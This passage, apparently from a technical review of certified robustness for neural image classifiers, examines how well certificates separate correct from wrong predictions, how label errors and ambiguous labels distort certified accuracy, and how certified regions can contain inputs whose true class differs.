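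Franco and colleagues trained four small networks, two fully connected and two convolutional, on ten classes of German traffic signs. One of the convolutional networks also learned from images altered to mislead it (adversarial training). The networks were between 84.8% and 92.7% accurate on 4,800 test images. The researchers then used bound propagation to certify the predictions at 400 L-infinity radii.

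Requiring a certificate at a small radius removed a much larger share of the wrong predictions than of the correct ones. In the main example, correct predictions fell from 90% to 80% of all images and wrong ones from 8% to 2%, so the requirement removed about 11% of the correct predictions and 75% of the errors. The error rate among the remaining predictions fell from about 8% to 2.4% (2/82). Of every 16 rejected predictions, 10 were correct, so most rejections would be false alarms if treated as warnings of an error, but errors were still over four times as common among rejected predictions as in the whole set.

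The useful radii were tiny. At a radius of about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step, the normally trained convolutional network had about 75% of all images correct and certified and about 1% wrong and certified. The fully connected networks did worse, with only about 50% of images correct and certified when 2% were wrong and certified. Franco and colleagues also drew these curves from the test images, so anyone using the method would first have to choose a radius on other labelled data.

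The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the separation across all radii. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction keeps its certificate up to a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that some radius separates the two groups perfectly. On the unaltered traffic signs, the four networks scored between 75.8% and 87.7%.

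*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) later tested the radius as an error detector on harder data. It estimated each radius with a fast attack, so the radii are not certified. On one normally trained network, the median L-infinity radius was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. The AUC was 83%, so when a correct prediction was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the larger radius about one time in six. Adversarial training raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.00049 but left the AUC almost unchanged. The median radius for wrong predictions nearly tripled, so a threshold that works well for one network may miss most errors on another.

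Yan and Weng then designed a training method that enlarges the radius for correct predictions and shrinks it for wrong ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, the radius reached an AUC of 95.9%, compared with 93.7% for the highest class probability, a standard measure of confidence. On ImageNet, the probability did better, with 86.8% compared with 84.7% for the radius. To catch 95% of the errors there, a system using the radius would also have to reject 53% of the correct predictions. The radius therefore helps identify wrong predictions, but a simpler score can do so better.

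Some inputs may simply be harder than others, which would help to explain the correlation. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of methods for training certifiable networks, compared networks from six such methods on 10,000 handwritten digits. If the methods failed independently, two networks with 90% certified accuracy would both succeed on 81% of the images. All six networks succeeded together, and failed together, on many more images than independence predicts. A badly written digit may lie near the decision boundary of almost any network, which makes both an error and a missing certificate more likely. In that case the missing certificate would result from the difficulty of the input, and errors with other causes might still occur on inputs that have certificates.

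### Unfamiliar data

The separation between right and wrong predictions weakens when the inputs differ from the training data. Franco and colleagues altered the traffic signs at random, without trying to mislead the networks, and measured the AUC again. For the two convolutional networks, with all figures in percent:

| Test images | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: AUC | Normal training: accuracy | Normal training: AUC |
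|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.8 | 87.7 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| Blurred | 85.7 | 82.4 | 91.7 | 79.7 |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 71.9 | 77.2 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Rescaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 50.9 |

Rescaling made most predictions wrong, and the radius was then almost useless for finding the errors. On blurred images, the normally trained network's accuracy fell by only one percentage point but its AUC fell by six, so certificates can become worse at separating errors from correct predictions even when accuracy barely changes.

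Inputs that belong to none of the classes are a further problem, because every label the network can give them is wrong. Franco and colleagues prove that almost any input to a ReLU network can be certified as robust if it is scaled up far enough. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and as an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, barring ties, one class's score grows faster than the others, so its lead keeps widening. The linear classifier behaves the same way. Its certified radius is 0.10 for the patch (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), but for a patch with ten times those values, the score is 51 − 4.6 = 46.4 and the radius is 46.4/5, or about 9.3. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that such inputs are unlikely in practice, because image values stay between 0 and 1.

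They therefore also tested real images. They trained larger networks on all 43 classes of traffic sign and compared certificates for signs with those for house numbers and for photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects. The AUC is the chance that a sign keeps its certificate to a larger radius than an unfamiliar image does. For three networks trained to be robust, it was between 55% and 72%. For a fourth network, which had learned from unrelated images to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, it was between 19% and 34%, so unfamiliar images usually kept their certificates to a larger radius than signs did. The same network's highest class probability separated signs from unfamiliar images with an AUC of about 98%.

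The results were better for networks trained on handwritten digits, where the AUC was between 78% and 94% against letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothes. In some of these comparisons, certification beat the standard methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs. But a certificate does not show which of these situations a system is in, and Franco and colleagues recommend combining certification with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

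### A warning signal for many inputs, no proof for one

If wrong predictions lack certificates more often than correct ones do, it makes sense to treat a missing certificate as a warning. A system could respond by asking a person, using a second sensor or slowing down. The benefit depends on three quantities: the network's accuracy a, the share t of correct predictions that have a certificate, and the share e of wrong predictions that have one. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy among certified predictions is

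a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·e).

In Franco's main example, t is about 0.89 and e is 0.25. If a is 0.92, the accuracy among certified predictions is about 97.6%. If harder inputs lower a to 0.40 while t and e stay the same, that accuracy falls to about 70%, though in practice t and e change too. If t and e become equal, the accuracy among certified predictions is just a, so a certificate gives no information about whether a prediction is correct. Under a successful attack of the kind that Vo and colleagues describe, almost every prediction is wrong and most still have certificates, so the accuracy among certified predictions is close to zero.

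Accuracy on certified predictions reaches 100% only if the network makes no errors or none of its errors get a certificate, and none of these experiments met either condition. An accuracy of 97.6% means about 24 errors in every 1,000 certified predictions. All 1,000 predictions, including the errors, have a valid proof that the output is constant around the input. A proof of correctness would have to rule out that a given prediction is one of the errors, which the certificate cannot do.

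A larger certified radius does not make a prediction more certain. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes robustness from uncertainty, though it considers changes to the probabilities a model has learned rather than changes to its input. In that setting, robustness measures how much uncertainty a prediction could withstand before it changed, regardless of how much uncertainty there actually is. Similarly, a certified radius gives a distance the input can move without changing the prediction, regardless of how uncertain that prediction is.

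Estimating the error rate among certified predictions therefore requires labels, however many proofs one has. Suppose people check 300 randomly drawn certified predictions and find them all correct. The error rate is then below 1% with about 95% confidence. This evidence comes from the 300 labels and applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. It does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker or kinds of scenes that the sample did not contain.

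## Wrong and ambiguous reference labels

Certified accuracy is measured against recorded labels, so when a label is wrong, a certified prediction that repeats the error counts as correct. How much this matters depends on how often labels are wrong.

### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They used trained classifiers to flag examples whose recorded label looked unlikely, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because the workers saw only flagged examples.

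Later audits covered every image in ImageNet's validation set and found about twice as many errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and report that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) uses the same annotations but excludes the 2% of images with an unsure annotation, and finds 11.1%. An older relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected classes proposed by models, gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the estimated error rate depends on who judges the labels.

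| Test set | Source | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guo, from about 50 human votes per image | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.83% |
| ImageNet | Guo, from the 2026 relabelling | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | Guo, from the older relabelling | 15.7% |

For traffic signs, the nearest equivalent is a test of human performance. In *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012), 12,630 images of German signs were divided among 32 people, whose answers matched the recorded labels on 98.84% of all images and 97.63% of speed limit signs. The mismatches are not necessarily label errors, because annotators had set the labels using full camera images, while the participants saw only small crops, some about 15 pixels across. Where a participant could not read the digits, the recorded label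 may well be right even though the crop contains too little information for a person or a network to confirm it.

Street scene datasets can also have objects that annotators missed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes. Researchers use these to test detectors, which draw a box around each car or pedestrian and name its class. Wrong classes were rare, at 2.6% of the original annotations in KITTI and 0.1% in Cityscapes. Missing objects were much more common. In KITTI, their number equalled 57.4% of the original annotations, although this includes small objects and areas that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. For objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators strongly agreed, the figure was 2.4% in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to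 Correction* (2025) reports at least 18% missing or inaccurate annotations for pedestrians in KITTI.

If a detector misses a pedestrian whom the annotators also missed, comparing its output with the annotations will not reveal the error. A certificate for that output would prove that the detector also misses the pedestrian in every nearby image.

### How label errors affect certified accuracy

Let M be the measured certified accuracy, and let T be the share of test points where the prediction matches the true label and is certified at the same radius. Assume for now that every input has exactly one correct label and that a share e of the recorded labels is wrong.

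A point with a right label counts the same way in M and T. A point with a wrong label can make them differ in two ways:

- The network repeats the wrong label and has a certificate. The point counts in M but not in T. Let u be the share of such points.
- The network gives the right answer and has a certificate. The point counts in T but not in M. Let v be the share of such points.

If the network has no certificate or gives some third answer, the point counts in neither. So M − T = u − v. Since no point belongs to both groups and every point in them has a wrong label, u + v is at most e. Therefore

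|M − T| ≤ e.

Suppose that a network's predictions on 600 of 1,000 test points are certified and match the labels, but 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. On those 30 points, 12 predictions are certified and match the wrong label, and 8 are certified and correct. Measured certified accuracy is 60%, and true certified accuracy is (600 − 12 + 8)/1,000 = 59.6%. Someone who knew only the measured figure and that 3% of the labels were wrong could conclude that true certified accuracy is between 57% and 63%.

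The same calculation works for the certified accuracies that Murray reported for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet:

| Test set and L2 radius | Measured certified accuracy | Share of wrong labels | Possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.15% | 95.25% to 95.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.8% | 35.15% to 36.75% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 11.1% | 37.9% to 60.1% |
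| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 11.1% | 0.9% to 23.1% |

Label errors hardly matter for the first two test sets, but for ImageNet at a radius of 3.0, they could in principle account for almost all of the certified accuracy. The ImageNet ranges are approximate because Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 images, and the share of wrong labels in that sample may differ from 11.1%.

The lower end of each range requires the network to repeat every wrong label and have a certificate each time. Guo's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a network repeats wrong labels, with or without a certificate. One ResNet-50 network disagrees with the recorded label on about 25% of ImageNet images. The label is wrong for 28% of those, or 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all images have wrong labels, the network must repeat the wrong label on the remaining 4%. About one in 18 of the predictions that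 match the recorded label is therefore wrong.

A network can reproduce errors in test labels it has never seen if its training labels contain the same kinds of error. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the original wrong labels of mislabelled images more often than smaller networks did, and matched the corrected labels less often.

Other label errors make networks look less accurate than they are. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong according to the recorded labels. Of the images with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong recorded label. A certified prediction that disagrees with the recorded label is therefore not always wrong.

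Label errors matter less for comparing methods than for making safety claims. Northcutt and colleagues report that correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But a safety claim needs the actual share of correct predictions, which a ranking does not provide.

### Inputs with several acceptable labels

The bound assumes that every input has one right answer. Northcutt and colleagues counted 2,916 ImageNet labels as wrong, but the workers agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of them. The workers saw both the recorded class and the suggested alternative in 597 images, saw neither in 293, and reached no majority on the other 598. Volkov and colleagues report that 33.3% of ImageNet images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class.

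A photograph of a dog with a ball has two right answers if both are classes. One can represent this by replacing the single answer c(x) with a set C(x) of acceptable labels and calling an output correct if it belongs to the set. A constant output is then correct over a ball exactly when

f(x) ∈ C(x′) for every x′ in the ball.

The set of acceptable labels can change from one input to the next, as long as it always contains the network's output. If "dog" and "ball" are both acceptable for every input in the perturbation ball, a network that switches between them is always correct but cannot get a robustness certificate for that region.

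A blurred speed limit sign, by contrast, has one correct reading, even if the image is too poor to show whether it is 30 or 80. Accepting both labels would be fair when grading a network that receives only the image, but a car would still drive too fast if its network classified a 30 sign as 80.

### Allowing some labels to share a region

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proposes two weaker properties for problems where confusing certain classes is harmless. Both use the set of k classes with the highest scores. A network is top-k robust at x if this set is the same for every input in the ball. Ordinary robustness is the case k = 1.

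- Relaxed top-K robustness requires the network to be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.
- Affinity robustness requires it to be top-k robust for some k, and requires those k classes to belong to one of the groups that the designer has listed in advance.

Suppose a network gives a satellite image the scores 5.0 for "highway", 4.8 for "river" and 2.0 for "forest", and no score can change by more than 0.5 within the ball. "River" could overtake "highway", so these bounds cannot prove an ordinary certificate. But "forest" can rise only to 2.5, while the other two cannot fall below 4.3, so "highway" and "river" remain the top two classes throughout the ball. If the designer has listed these as a group, the network is affinity robust for this image.

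The number k has to be flexible because a network can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-2 robust. If one class scores well above two nearly tied runners-up, a small perturbation can swap the runners-up, which changes the top two classes but not the top class.

Leino and Fredrikson tested the idea on EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images with ten types of land use. Each image has exactly one recorded label, even if it shows a road crossing a river. At an L2 radius of 0.141, the average results were:

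| Property | Certified, with the recorded label in the certified set | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| Affinity: any class may share with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| Affinity: the two crop classes may also share | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |

The ordinary network failed to certify 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those. Many of the certified sets made sense, such as "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through a field. But a certified set of three classes counts as correct if any of them is the recorded label, so the higher scores do not mean that the relaxed networks make fewer mistakes.

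Neither property requires the true label, so a system can check both while in use. For the same reason, neither establishes that the labels in the set are acceptable for a given image. The affinity groups are the same for every image, so if the network certifies "highway" and "river" for a road through a dry field, "river" is permitted even though it is wrong. Leino and Fredrikson also group some classes only because they look alike, but visual similarity would be a poor reason to let two speed limits share a region.

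### Reported violations that were acceptable answers

In the braking example, a verifier could report a counterexample where the network had changed its answer correctly. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens with images. The paper uses an oracle that returns a set of labels for each input. A counterexample x′ is a false positive if the oracle's set for x′ includes the network's answer. In one example, the verifier altered a handwritten 0 until the network answered 6, but the altered digit resembled a 6.

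Having people judge every counterexample was impractical, so Afzal and colleagues used a group of other networks as the oracle. A label entered the set if at least three of nine networks predicted it for MNIST, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images from each dataset, with three networks per dataset.

They report false positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10. According to their detailed counts, each rate covers only one network at a radius of 0.03, with 48 false positives among 695 counterexamples for MNIST and 12 among 615 for CIFAR-10. Across all networks and radii, the rates are 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

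Afzal and colleagues also checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye. On MNIST, they rejected 13 of the 48 answers that the oracle had accepted, and accepted 44 of the 647 that it had rejected. In total, 48 − 13 + 44 = 79 of the 695 answers were acceptable, or 11.4%. The paper states 12.86%, but it also gives the share of genuine violations as 88.63%, which agrees with 11.4%. The oracle, a group of networks, had accepted only 35 of the 79 acceptable answers, so it was a poor substitute for human judgement. On CIFAR-10, the check by eye found 35 of 615 answers acceptable, or 5.7%.

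A failed certificate therefore does not prove that the network makes an error in the ball, even when the verifier returns a counterexample. This MNIST network's answer was acceptable for about one counterexample in nine and wrong for the rest, so a counterexample is still strong evidence of an error.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to require every output in the ball to belong to the oracle's set for the centre x. On the same MNIST network and radius, the number of certified images rose from 294 to 307, and acceptable answers fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. Across all the MNIST tests, certificates rose by 7%, from 1,572 to 1,682. *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025) describes how to express many such variants of robustness by adding a few layers to the network, so that an existing verifier can check them.

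The new property still takes its labels from the centre. Suppose the centre is a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and another image in the ball is clearly a 7. The property allows the network to answer 1 for the second image, which is wrong. If instead the centre is clearly a 1 and the second image could be either, the property forbids the acceptable answer 7. A set of labels therefore allows for ambiguity at the centre, but applying it to the whole ball still requires an assumption like truth proximity.

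### A limit on certified accuracy from uncertain labels

If labels are uncertain, even the best possible network will sometimes disagree with them. For example, if a certain blurred image comes from a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve is called the Bayes error.

Zhang and Sun extend this idea to certified accuracy. They calculate an upper limit from the distribution of each class and the radius, without reference to any particular network:

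1. Spread the label of every input evenly over the ball around it. Points near a class boundary then receive labels from both sides.
2. Give each point its most likely label after this spreading, which divides the space into regions.
3. Count every input within the radius of a border between regions as a loss, because a network with the same borders would not have a constant output around it.
4. For the remaining inputs, add the probability that the label is not the most likely one.

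The limit is 100% minus the total loss. In the braking example, suppose distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 m, the right answer changes at 30 m, and the radius is 2 m. Inputs between 28 m and 32 m account for a loss of 4%, so the limit is 96%. If 5% of the labels are also wrong at random, the limit falls by 5% of that 96%, to 91.2%. A network that switches at exactly 30 m reaches this limit.

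Zhang and Sun calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, or two brightness steps. They report that the best result was 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. If the limit is right, the 2023 result can be improved by at most 4.65 percentage points.

The accuracy of the limit depends on how well the class distributions are estimated. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each sample image and adds up the bumps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in so many dimensions the samples lie far apart, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The method is more reliable for Moons, an artificial dataset whose distributions have exact formulas. The limit for Moons was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

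Uncertainty in the original labels also explains only a small part of the CIFAR-10 limit. Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error of their two image datasets at 3.1% to 5.2%, while the 67.49% limit corresponds to a loss of 32.51%. Most of the loss therefore comes from spreading labels over the balls, and depends on how close together the estimated classes lie. They acknowledge the objection that real image classes may be well separated, but reply that photography and compression lose information and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images.

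The formula also does not give a true upper limit for every distribution. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only between 50 m and 52.5 m, with distances again spread evenly from 0 to 100 m and a radius of 2 m. The steps above place borders at 50 m and 52.5 m and count everything from 48 m to 54.5 m as a loss, which gives a limit of 93.5%. But a network that always answers "no" is certified everywhere and is right 97.5% of the time, because ignoring a small region can lose less accuracy than drawing a border around it. On CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, ignoring an entire class would misclassify a tenth of the images, but ignoring small pockets of a class might lose little accuracy.

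Results from randomized smoothing suggest that the 67.49% limit for CIFAR-10 is better treated as a rough estimate than as a proven ceiling. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports certified accuracy of 81% at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 63% at 0.5. If each of an image's 3,072 values changes by at most 2/255, the total change has an L2 length of at most √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.435. A certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers the whole L-infinity ball of radius 2/255, so smoothing had already reached at least 63% in 2019, slightly above the figure that Zhang and Sun give for 2023. At a radius of 0.435, the best result must lie between 63% and 81%, and linear interpolation gives about 68%. These certificates have a small chance of being wrong, and they apply to smoothed classifiers, but the limit is supposed to hold for any classifier.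 Researchers still use this dataset and radius, for instance in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), so they can compare new results with the estimate.

A weaker requirement reduces the conflict between robustness and uncertain labels but does not remove it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers networks whose output may change on a small part of the ball. The paper proves that the Bayes error still limits accuracy, but that this limit corresponds to the one for full robustness over a much smaller ball.

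Zhang and Sun's 67.49% limit applies to certified accuracy as researchers usually measure it. They also calculate a stricter limit for networks whose outputs must match the neighbours' own labels, and note that ordinary certified accuracy can exceed it. The stricter test lowered their clothing network's score by 32 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 score from 60.12% to 54.26%.

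## Certified regions that cross a true class boundary

A certificate guarantees that a network gives the same output throughout a ball around an input. Even if that output is correct at the centre, the ball may include inputs whose true class is different, and the network is wrong on those. Finding out whether this happens at the radii researchers use largely requires experiments with people.

### The smallest class-changing distance

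Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study inputs of this kind, known as invariance adversarial examples. Suppose the network f is right at x. Then x′ is an invariance adversarial example within radius r if

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,
- f(x′) = f(x), and
- c(x′) ≠ c(x), where x′ still belongs to one of the classes.

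The last condition excludes images that no longer show anything recognisable. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse case, in which the output changes but the ground truth does not.

The smallest class-changing distance, ε*(x), is the length of the shortest change that turns x into a member of another class:

ε*(x) = the minimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that belong to a class other than c(x).

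If the certified radius r is at least this distance, ε*(x), the certified ball must contain an error. Suppose the network classifies x correctly, so f(x) = c(x). The ball contains some x′ with c(x′) ≠ c(x), but the certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) = c(x), so f(x′) ≠ c(x′). In the braking example, ε*(x) at 31 m is about 1 m and the certified radius is 4 m, so the ball must contain errors.

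The proof assumes only that the network is certified around x and classifies x correctly. Better training therefore cannot remove the error while both remain true. Researchers can also search for inputs near x with a different true class before choosing a network. Any network that classifies x correctly and has a certified region around x that contains such an input will misclassify that input.

An earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), used the term more broadly, with no limit on the distance. The limit matters because, without it, the term can include errors that lie outside any certified ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an artificial example. A classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point with 500 coordinates lies on. The spheres have the same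 centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier ignores 10 of the coordinates. By changing only those 10, an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. For a typical point, this takes a move of about 0.7, but a move of about 0.15 in other directions changes the output, so no certified ball around the point could be large enough to include the error.

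### Digits that change class inside certified balls

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten digits, and Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, extended the work a year later. Their automated method starts from an MNIST test image and searches for a similar training image of a different digit, which it may rotate, shift, shear or resize. It then moves each pixel of the original towards this target by at most the chosen L-infinity radius. With a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can brighten to 0.4 and a white one can darken to 0.6. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same kind of limit.

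Forty people then classified the resulting images. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Under the stated rule, a label had changed if at least 70% of the people who saw an image chose the same new digit. All the evaluators gave the same answer on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Altered digits | L-infinity radius | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
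| Handmade | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| Handmade | 0.4 | 88% |

The 21% figure is somewhat uncertain. Both papers give it, but the text of the earlier one reports that only 14 of 100 images met the 70% rule, while 74 kept their label and 12 had no agreement. The higher figure may include images where the new digit received the most votes without reaching 70%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with 87% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 on the 100 automated images for that radius. Its output matched the original labels on 96% of them but the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human labels on 12%. A network that never changed its answer would score about the same, since people had changed their answer on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

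The certificates alone imply many of these errors. If 87 of the 100 original digits had a correct, certified label, at most 13 of the 37 images with a new label came from the other originals, so at least 24 were errors inside certified balls. For the handmade images, the same reasoning gives at least 75%. Tramèr and colleagues accept the proof behind the 87% as mathematically correct, but they deny that the network is right on 87% of digits under attack, because the proof counts the original label as right throughout each ball.

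Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple way for a network to become this insensitive, which is to first round every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely affects the rounded image. Suppose someone fades the unwanted strokes of the original digit to 0.6 and draws a new digit in grey at a brightness of 0.4. A person may read the new digit, but the rounding deletes the new strokes and restores the old ones.

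Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost free of grey, so the test set contains nothing like the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial problem, simplified here. Each input consists of two numbers. The first is −0.5 or 0.5, and its sign determines the class. The second is −1 or 1 and has the same sign as the first in 99% of the data, but only because of how the data was collected. A network that uses only the second number has a certified accuracy of 99% at an L-infinity radius of 0.99. Yet changing the first number by just over 0.5 can change the true class, so every certified ball contains inputs that the network misclassifies.

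Training for robustness also seems to make networks worse on such images. At a radius of 0.4, an undefended network matched the new human label on 51% of the automated images that had changed class, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. The larger the changes a network was trained to resist, the worse it did. The comparison is less reliable at a radius of 0.3, where the undefended network scored 33% in the later paper but its counterpart in the earlier paper scored 0% on a small number of images.

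These experiments prove that certified balls around real test images can contain errors, but they cover a narrow case. The images are simple digits, and changes of 0.3 or 0.4 are a large part of the brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which networks were robust at such radii. They deliberately altered the images to change their class, which random noise of the same size would almost never do. The results therefore do not show how often a system would encounter such an error by chance.

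### The gap between classes

Most experiments use radii much smaller than the distances between images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances on four datasets, using the L-infinity distance:

| Dataset | Smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class | Smallest gap between training images of different classes | Usual radius |
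|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the gap is more than twice the usual radius.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if inputs of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Suppose the classifier returns the class of the nearest known input. If an input x moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. They conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on the datasets they measured. They acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distributions, but argue that very close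 pairs from different classes must be rare because the test sets contain almost none.

This is good evidence that a network can keep the centre's label throughout the ball, but much weaker evidence that the label is right throughout it. Suppose a dataset for the braking example contains 25 m, labelled "brake", and 40 m, labelled "do not brake", with nothing in between. The gap is 15 m, so a classifier can give a constant answer within 7.5 m of each. But the ball around 25 m extends to 32.5 m, and the right answer changes at 30 m. If the nearest sample of another class is labelled correctly, its distance from x is an upper limit on ε*(x). The argument needs a lower limit, and this distance may not be one, because closer inputs that nobody sampled may also belong to another class.

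In MNIST, every test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class. An altered digit within 0.4 of its original is therefore at least 0.412 from all of those training digits, and closer to its original than to any of them. Under the nearest-image rule, all the altered digits at a radius of 0.4 keep their original labels, but people read a different digit in 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand.

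Measured distances between images of different classes can show that truth proximity fails at some radii. If two such images are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both. If each image has only one right answer, the halfway image cannot share its answer with both, so truth proximity fails at a radius of D/2 for at least one of the two. For the closest pair of MNIST training digits, D/2 is about 0.37. For the closest pair of house numbers, it is 0.047, or 12 brightness steps out of 255, which is not far above the usual radius of 8.

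Photographs in a dataset are far apart partly because everything in them differs, including the background and lighting, but changing the class may require changing only one object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by a change of L2 length 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird clearly visible. That length is over six times the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy on ImageNet, but small or faint objects need much smaller changes. Shifting all three colour values of n pixels by d requires an L2 length of √(3n) × d, so a length of 3.0 is enough to shift 300 pixels, a patch of about 17 by 17, by 0.1 each. A distant pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark road might differ from the background by no more than that. If a detector had a certificate of radius 3.0 for this image, its output would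 be the same with and without the pedestrian.

Contrast matters under the L-infinity distance too. A radius of 8/255 is enough to erase an object of any size if its colour values all differ from the background by at most 8/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given radius can change the label a human would give it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs. A radius that is safe for most images in a dataset may therefore be too large for some.

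### Evidence at smaller radii

Researchers have often treated an L-infinity radius of 8/255 as safe for CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues do so because they consider changes of that size imperceptible. They judge that at 16/255 some images look partly like another class, and that at 32/255 many have changed class.

Two later findings cast doubt on the safety of 8/255. First, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people recognised most images as altered when the changes were 4/255 or larger, and over 80% at 8/255. This weakens the argument that labels must stay the same because nobody can see the difference, but it does not show that any label changed, since someone can notice a change and still give the image the same label.

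In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under a standard set of attacks at this radius. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong, and the people rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images counted as invalid.

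Of these, 39% (about 280 images) were "deceptive", meaning most of the people made the same wrong prediction as the network. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object. The deceptive images are the closest match to a changed ground truth. The network may have been right to change its answer on many of them, although the benchmark counted an error.

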